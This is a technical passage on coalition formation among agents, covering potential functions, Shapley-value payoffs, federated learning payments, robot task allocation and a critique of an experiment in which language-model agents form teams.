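Rosenthal's potential also covers harder problems, because it allows personal costs, and a very high cost rules an agent out of a task. Suppose each task gives a reward of 3 if at least three agents are there and nothing otherwise, and each task is open to only three particular agents. The team can earn a total reward of 1 per agent only if some of these triples cover every agent exactly once. Deciding whether they do is the NP-complete problem from the proof about additive games. Finding the best partition is therefore NP-hard, even though rewards depend only on coalition size. Meyers and Schulz (2008) classify many variants of the planner's problem in Rosenthal's games, of which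 some are solvable in polynomial time, many are NP-hard, and some are hard to approximate within any finite factor.

Single moves still end at a stable partition in the game with triples, but they don't solve the planner's problem. If all agents are idle, none earns anything by being the first to join a task, so they all stay idle and the total is 0.

The table lists the conditions under which each result holds and an example of what breaks it.

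| Assumption | Conclusion | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| All agents have the same size-only payoff on a task, apart from a personal cost | Every order of improving moves ends at a Nash stable partition | A chaser and a loner, who react to company in opposite ways |
| Payoffs are size-only and decreasing, but may differ between agents | A Nash stable partition exists, and one schedule reaches it in $n(n+1)/2$ moves | Existence fails if an agent wants company; the limit on moves fails for some orders, as in the three-agent cycle |
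| Agents are identical and can take every task, returns diminish, and agents compare marginal contributions | Every Nash stable partition has the best total | A task that needs two agents, different travel costs, or equal share |
| Payoffs are size-only and decreasing, but may differ between agents | From a Nash stable partition, a group move that benefits every mover leaves all head counts unchanged | Two agents who leave (4,0) together for task B |
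| Payoffs are size-only, decreasing and the same for all agents | No group can leave a Nash stable partition with a gain for every member | Agents with different favourite tasks, who can gain by exchanging places |

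## When the reward depends on who is in the coalition

A strong agent earns 10 alone, a weak one earns 2 alone, and together they earn 14. If they split this equally, each gets 7, so the strong agent leaves to earn 10 alone. The weak agent is left with 2 and gains by following. This is the run-and-chase game again, so no partition is Nash stable.

This cannot happen when agents are identical and rewards depend only on coalition size, because Rosenthal's potential then guarantees a stable partition. Here the strong agent contributes more than the weak one but receives the same payoff. The agents stay together under two other payoff rules.

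| Payoff rule | Strong agent, alone → together | Weak agent, alone → together | Sum of payoffs when together | Is working together Nash stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 10 → 7 | 2 → 7 | 14 | No |
| Marginal contribution | 10 → 12 | 2 → 4 | 16 | Yes |
| Shapley value | 10 → 11 | 2 → 3 | 14 | Yes |

Marginal contribution gives the strong agent 14 − 2 = 12 and the weak agent 14 − 10 = 4. These add up to 16, but the coalition earns only 14. Such a shortfall matters only if someone has to pay out the payoffs.

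The Shapley value has no such shortfall. The strong agent adds 10 if it arrives first and 12 if it arrives second, or 11 on average, and the weak agent adds 3 on average. Each gets 1 more than it would alone, so neither leaves.

This works for any rewards, as long as each coalition's reward depends only on its own members. A construction by Hart and Mas-Colell gives each coalition $C$ with reward $w(C)$ the number

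$$Q(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\Big[w(C)+\sum_{i\in C}Q(C\setminus\{i\})\Big],\qquad Q(\emptyset)=0.$$

The Shapley value of agent $i$ in $C$ is $Q(C)-Q(C\setminus\{i\})$. When an agent moves, the sum of $Q$ over all coalitions therefore changes by the agent's own gain, so this sum is a potential function. In the example, $Q$ is 10 for the strong agent alone, 2 for the weak agent alone and (14 + 10 + 2)/2 = 13 for the pair. If the weak agent joins the strong one, its payoff rises from 2 to 3 and the potential rises from 12 to 13.

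The Shapley value is difficult to use because it requires so much information. To calculate it in a coalition of 20, an agent needs the reward of every group that the 20 could form, which is more than a million numbers, while it needs only two to calculate its marginal contribution. Other repairs need less information because they assume more about the rewards.

### Equal values within each pair

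In the example, cooperation produces an extra 2, and the Shapley value splits it equally. The same equal split works for larger coalitions in an additive game with symmetric values, where agents $i$ and $j$ each receive $v_{ij}$ when they are in the same coalition.

The potential is the sum of $v_{ij}$ over all pairs that share a coalition. When agent $i$ moves from coalition $C$ to coalition $D$, only the pairs that include $i$ change, so the potential changes by

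$$\sum_{j\in D}v_{ij}-\sum_{j\in C\setminus\{i\}}v_{ij},$$

which is the agent's own gain. Frank, Novaković and Romen (2026), in *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation*, credit this argument to *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*. It guarantees that improving moves end at a Nash stable partition, in whatever order the agents move.

Symmetry allows two agents to dislike each other, but only equally. If a chaser values a loner at 1 and the loner values the chaser at −1, the game is not symmetric and the potential no longer exists. Some games without symmetry still have an obvious stable partition. As Brandt and colleagues point out, the coalition of all agents is Nash stable if no value is negative, and the partition in which everyone is alone is Nash stable if no value is positive.

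Symmetry guarantees that agents eventually stop moving, but they may take a long time. If every value is −1, 0 or 1, each move raises the potential by at least 1. The potential of 100 agents lies between −4,950 and 4,950, so they settle after at most 9,900 moves. With arbitrary values, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of agents. *Computing Stable Outcomes in Symmetric Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Gairing and Savani, 2019) showed that finding a stable partition with arbitrary values is PLS-complete, as it is for the dinner guests who swap tables.

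Pair values also cannot describe every reward. Suppose a task pays 30 to a team with a pilot, a medic and an engineer, and nothing to any smaller team. Each pair earns nothing, so pair values that match the pairs' rewards are all 0 and add up to 0 for the full team, which earns 30. A designer can still choose positive pair values to bring the three together, but the potential then no longer corresponds to the team total.

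### Paying for pairs in federated learning

In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. If their data differ, separate models for smaller groups may serve them better than one model for everyone. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* uses pair values to pay participants who form such groups.

Each coalition $S$ produces a surplus $W(S)$, which is the value of its model minus all costs. A coordinator receives the value of the model and pays the participants so that each one's net gain is the sum of its pair values. The coordinator keeps the rest, and the payments are affordable if

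$$2\sum_{\text{pairs }\{i,j\}\text{ in }S}v_{ij}\;\le\;W(S)\quad\text{for every coalition }S.$$

The factor of 2 appears because both members of a pair receive $v_{ij}$. Unlike marginal-contribution payments, payments under this rule never add up to more than the coalition earns. Only the payments, not the physical surplus, have to be sums over pairs.

The total surplus equals twice the potential plus what the coordinator keeps. Participants' moves raise the potential but don't account for the coordinator's share, so they can lead away from the best partition. The following example uses numbers scaled up from one in the paper.

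| Coalition | Surplus | Paid to participants | Kept by the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| {1,2} | 10 | 5 each | 0 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | 2 | 1 each | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 14 | 6, 6 and 2 | 0 |

The best partition is {1,2}, {3}, with a total of 20. But participant 3 gets nothing alone and 2 with the others, so it joins them, and the total falls to 14. The coalition of all three is the only Nash stable partition. In general, the total of the stable partition with the highest potential is below the best total by at most the amount the coordinator would keep in the best partition. Here that amount is 10.

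Affordable pair values do not guarantee a high total surplus. For example, if two participants would earn a surplus of 100 together and 0.5 each apart, a pair value of −1 is affordable but keeps them apart. To avoid this, the pair values also have to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and five instances with four participants each. Estimating the surpluses took 1,875 training runs, 25 for each of the 15 possible coalitions in each instance. The pair payments led to the best partition in all five instances, after at most four moves. Under equal share, three of the five instances had no Nash stable partition, and every sequence of moves tested in those three ended in a cycle.

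The participants in these instances had little to gain from cooperation. In three instances the best partition left everyone alone, and in the other two it contained one pair and two participants working alone. When accuracy was worth only a fifth as much, two instances were excluded because a participant's surplus was negative even when it worked alone. In the other three, the best stable partition earned 4 to 23 per cent less than the best partition.

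The payments also depend on good estimates. With five training runs per coalition, the study's estimates of 27 of 30 pair values had the same sign as separate estimates from 20 runs. Testing every coalition is feasible for four participants, but 20 participants can form more than a million coalitions, each needing its own model.

### Robots with different services

A designer can also classify agents by what they do instead of by individual identity. *GRAPE-S* (Diehl and Adams, 2023) extends GRAPE to robots that offer different services, such as aerial surveillance or clearing a building. Each task needs a certain number of robots for each service and yields its full value only if it has all of them. Each robot performs one service on one task. LN-GRAPE-S, the method for ten thousand robots described earlier, builds on GRAPE-S.

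If a service on some task needs $r$ robots and has $k$, each of them gets

$$p(k)=e^{\,1-k/r}.$$

The payoff is 1 when the service has exactly as many robots as it needs, more than 1 when it has too few and less than 1 when it has too many. It depends only on how many robots provide that service on that task, so each service on each task works like a separate task with a size-only payoff. Rosenthal's potential therefore applies, with some robots unable to join some of these tasks. The payoff also decreases as robots are added, which is the condition that Diehl and Adams rely on.

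The real reward still depends on who is in the team, because a task that needs a pilot and a medic earns nothing with two pilots. The robots' payoffs do not reflect this, so some stable partitions are poor. Suppose a robot that can be a pilot or a medic fills the only place for a pilot, while a robot that can only be a pilot is idle and the place for a medic is empty. The first robot gets a payoff of 1 in either role, so it has no reason to move.

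Pair-GRAPE-S adds a step for this case. The idle robot asks to take the versatile robot's place, and the versatile robot fills the vacancy. The idle robot's payoff rises from 0 to 1, and the versatile robot's stays at 1. If both agents had to gain, the original partition would already be pairwise stable, so the improvement comes only from exchanges that leave one robot's payoff unchanged but that it agrees to anyway.

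Diehl and Adams tested GRAPE-S in 800 simulated missions with 100 to 1,000 robots. It reached the full value of all tasks whenever each robot could perform only one service or all of them. It sometimes fell short when there were ten services and each robot could perform five, and its lowest result was 89.7 per cent of that value. Pair-GRAPE-S reached the full value in all 200 such missions and needed its extra step in 111 of them. Its longest run took a little over eight minutes, while one auction method often took 20 to 30 minutes with 1,000 robots.

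Every mission had exactly as many robots as the tasks needed. This matters because the payoff above does not depend on the value of a task. Suppose two robots face two tasks that need two robots each, one worth 50 and the other worth 1. The first robot gets $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, on either task. The second would get 1 if it joined the first robot and 1.65 on the other task, so it goes there. Both tasks remain half-staffed, so the team earns nothing, although it could earn 50. With a shortage of robots, the payoffs would have to favor the more valuable tasks.

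### Starting from a matching

Another approach puts robots in good places before they start to move. In *Scalable hedonic coalition formation for task allocation with heterogeneous robots* (Czarnecki and Dutta, 2021), robots have up to three capabilities, such as particular sensors, and each task lists the capabilities it needs. A robot's payoff on a task is 1 for every capability the task can use, minus 0.1 for every unused one, plus a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for closer tasks. If the capability part of the payoff is negative, it counts as 0.

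A matching algorithm first assigns one well-suited robot to each task. The remaining robots then choose the tasks that give them the highest payoff. After that, robots switch tasks one at a time, starting with the robot that has the lowest payoff, as long as switching raises their own payoff.

The stability proof has a gap. It covers only the case where one robot keeps changing tasks while the others stay put, so it does not exclude cycles in which several robots take turns switching, as the strong and the weak agent do. It also relies on a result for games with non-negative values between agents, where the coalition of all agents is stable because no agent gains by being alone, but robots that choose among tasks can still interfere with each other.

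A potential function can close most of this gap. Suppose a robot counts only the capabilities that its task would lack without it. Its payoff is 1.1 for each of these, minus 0.1 for each capability it has, plus its closeness score for the task. The deduction is the same on every task, so it does not affect the robot's choice. The potential is 1.1 times the number of needs that the robots meet, plus the sum of their closeness scores. When a robot switches tasks, the potential changes by exactly that robot's gain. The argument covers everything except the rule that raises negative balances to 0.

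In small tests with two or four tasks and up to 12 robots, the method averaged 78 to 91 per cent of the best total. A greedy method that compares all possible coalitions did better with two tasks, at up to 96 per cent, but fell to 70 per cent in one setting with four. The main advantage of matching is speed. It assigned 2,000 robots to 400 tasks in 1.57 seconds. Czarnecki and Dutta used a central version of the algorithm, so one computer needs to know every robot's position and capabilities.

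### When values change or are unknown

Agents often learn about each other while they work, so a stable partition may become unstable. Frank and colleagues study additive games in which one value changes at a time and ask how many agents must change coalitions to restore stability. Deciding whether a given number of coalition changes is enough is NP-complete, even if only one pair of agents changes its opinion and all values are −1, 0 or 1.

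Over a long series of changes, however, repairs in symmetric games with these three values take at most two moves per change on average. A change lowers the potential by at most 2, when a pair in the same coalition goes from 1 to −1. Each improving move raises the potential by at least 1, and the potential has an upper bound. The agents can make these moves themselves, by starting from the old partition and moving whenever they gain.

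With larger values, a change in how one pair of agents value each other can change everyone's coalition. In one example, two leaders have 49 followers each, and each follower values its own leader at 100 and every other agent at 1. If the leaders value each other at −10,000, the only Nash stable partition has two camps of 50. If they value each other at 10,000, it has all 100 agents together. Each time the leaders switch between these values, 50 agents have to move. A follower never leaves its leader for the other camp, because the 98 agents other than itself and its leader are worth only 98 to it in total.

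Rules that require consent can reduce the disruption. In symmetric games without zero values, Frank and colleagues prove that at most three agents need to change coalitions after one update if both the old and the new coalition must agree to a move. This bound depends on symmetry. Suppose each of 100 agents in a ring values the next agent at 1 and all others at −1. The coalition of all agents is stable under this consent rule because each agent has a neighbour who would object to its leaving. If one agent stops liking the next, at least 97 agents must move to reach a stable partition again.

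Sometimes nobody knows the values in advance. Cohen (2026), in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, gives the example of a consulting firm that has only records of past projects because trying out new teams is impractical. Cohen assumes symmetric values, which guarantee that a stable partition exists, and lets agents belong to several coalitions at once. The aim is an approximately stable coalition structure, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by moving.

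How much a firm can learn depends on what it recorded. Suppose agent 4 has always worked with agents 1 and 2 together and received 3 in total. If the firm recorded only totals, it can predict agent 4's payoff with both of them but not with agent 1 alone, which could be 3 or −1, for example. If it recorded 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, it can predict both payoffs.

Cohen proves that, when the data include records for each pair, they must cover the situations that arise when a single agent leaves a stable partition, and that no weaker requirement is enough. Records of a stable partition alone are not sufficient because they don't show the moves that the agents rejected. When the data include only totals, Cohen's guarantee needs a stricter condition on the data.

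### A test with language-model agents

Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, apply the theory to programs that use language models to decide which team to join. Their six agents ran on models from 2024, with two agents each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each agent $i$ has a score $c_{id}$ between 0 and 1 for each of three skills $d$, which are mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A coalition $S$ with $k$ members has the value

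$$v(S)=\frac13\sum_{d}\max_{i\in S}c_{id}-0.15\,k^{1.3},$$

and each member's payoff is an equal share of it. The first part is the average of the best score for each skill, so a second expert in the same skill adds nothing. The second part is the cost of coordination, which is 0.15 for a single agent, 0.37 for two, 0.63 for three and 0.91 for four.

Equal share can again rule out stable partitions, and the paper gives its own example of a weak agent that chases a strong one.

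In each of 2,400 episodes, the agents received a question and a starting partition. In every round, each agent stated whether it wanted to change coalitions, and one of the agents that wanted to could move. The episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers then asked every agent three times about each alternative coalition and counted the partition as Nash stable if no agent preferred to move.

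The experiment had six conditions of 400 episodes each, and three of them compared ways of prompting the agents. One prompt asked directly for a preference. Chain-of-thought prompting asked them to reason step by step. Coalition-of-Thought, the researchers' own method, told them to list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each coalition's performance, consider coordination costs and then compare their shares.

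| Prompting method | Nash stable partitions | Same preference when asked again | Average rounds | Average accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% | 18.3 | 72% |
| Chain of thought | 58.4% | 74% | 14.2 | 75% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% | 11.4 | 81% |

Randomly assigned partitions passed the test in 28.3 per cent of episodes. Stability fell from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten. Teams made up entirely of GPT-4 agents or entirely of Claude agents were more stable than mixed teams, but mixed teams answered more questions correctly.

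### The existence theorem and the measured errors

Guo and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, a Nash stable partition exists and agents find it quickly. One condition is that every improving move also raises the sum of all coalitions' values. Another is that agents have an error margin $\epsilon<\delta/2$, where any two different payoffs of an agent are at least $\delta$ apart. An agent with error margin $\epsilon$ reliably prefers the better of two coalitions whenever the payoffs differ by more than $\epsilon$.

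The researchers put $\delta$ at about 0.08, so the margin must be below 0.04. They measured margins of 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, which are 3.5 to 5.5 times the limit. The theorem therefore does not apply to the agents in the experiment, as the researchers acknowledge.

The mismatch is worse with the published skill scores, which would give the stronger GPT-4 agent 0.185 in a pair with one of the Claude agents and 0.182 in a pair with one of the Llama agents. These payoffs differ by only 0.003, so $\delta$ cannot be 0.08, and the error margin would have to be below 0.002.

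For agents that make mistakes, the paper offers a lower bound on the probability of stability instead. It multiplies the probabilities that agents answer consistently on five close decisions and ten easy ones, and then the probability that consistent agents reach a stable partition:

$$0.86^5\times0.98^{10}\times0.90\approx0.35.$$

The observed rate of 73.2 per cent is above this bound, but this only weakly supports the theory, because the bound is less than half the observed rate and the factor 0.90 comes from the same experiment. Replacing 0.90 with the paper's theoretical minimum of 0.38 lowers the bound to about 15 per cent.

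### Stable by whose payoffs?

With these skill scores, the formula gives each of the six agents between 0.51 and 0.57 for working alone. The best pair has a value of 0.38, or 0.19 for each member, and larger coalitions give each member even less. Every agent is therefore better off alone, whatever the others do. The only Nash stable partition is the one with six single agents, and it also has the highest total. The same is true if a question needs only one of the three skills.

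The agents in the experiment, however, ended up in coalitions averaging 2.1 members. In an episode that the paper presents as a success, a GPT-4 agent that had been alone joined two others because its strength in mathematics complemented their factual knowledge. By the formula, this cut its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

The two results are compatible because the agents' stated preferences, not the formula, determined whether a partition counted as stable. Only one of the 203 possible partitions of six agents is stable under the formula, yet randomly assigned partitions passed the test in more than a quarter of the episodes. The 73.2 per cent therefore measures how often no agent asked to move, even if one could have gained by moving under the formula.

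This also explains why stability rose so closely with consistency. An agent that changes its answer when asked again is more likely to object to some partition, whatever its payoff. Coalition-of-Thought made the answers more consistent, and their correlation with the formula's ranking also rose, from 0.58 under direct questions to 0.71. But the prompts also steered the agents towards complementary skills, which the agents may have weighted more heavily than the coordination cost.

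The agents' choices may still have been sensible. Accuracy was highest under Coalition-of-Thought, and mixed teams did better than single-model teams, so the formula may overstate the drawbacks of working together. This remains uncertain because the experiment measured accuracy only for the coalitions that formed. A clearer test would reward the agents for measured performance and check the final partitions against those rewards.

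### Skills that overlap

Language-model agents raise another problem when their skills overlap. Eslami's *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* considers a system that chooses which agents should work on a task. The system repeatedly adds the agent with the largest marginal contribution, as long as that contribution exceeds the cost of using the agent. In a simulation with eight candidates, this rule used about two agents on average and reached 99.5 per cent of the best result, while using all eight reached 38.8 per cent. The rule's result fell to as low as 66 per cent of the best when the agents did not have diminishing returns or the estimates of their contributions were noisy.

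The system chooses the team, but the agents might prefer to leave it. The core contains every division of a coalition's reward that gives each group of members at least what the group could earn by itself. A classic result is that the Shapley value is in the core if agents add more to larger groups than to smaller ones. Eslami points out that this result does not carry over to agents with diminishing returns.

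The vehicles from the introduction show why. One vehicle earns 5 from a target, and two together earn 7.5. The Shapley value gives each 3.75, but each could earn 5 alone, and no division of 7.5 gives both at least 5. With diminishing returns, a coalition never earns more than the sum of what its members could earn alone, so its core is empty unless the two amounts are equal.

The calculation assumes that an agent that leaves can still earn its reward alone. If there is only one target and the remaining agents destroy it first, the agent that left may earn nothing, so staying may be its best choice. Whether such teams are stable depends on what happens to the task after an agent leaves. Eslami leaves core, Nash and pairwise stability in this setting to future work.
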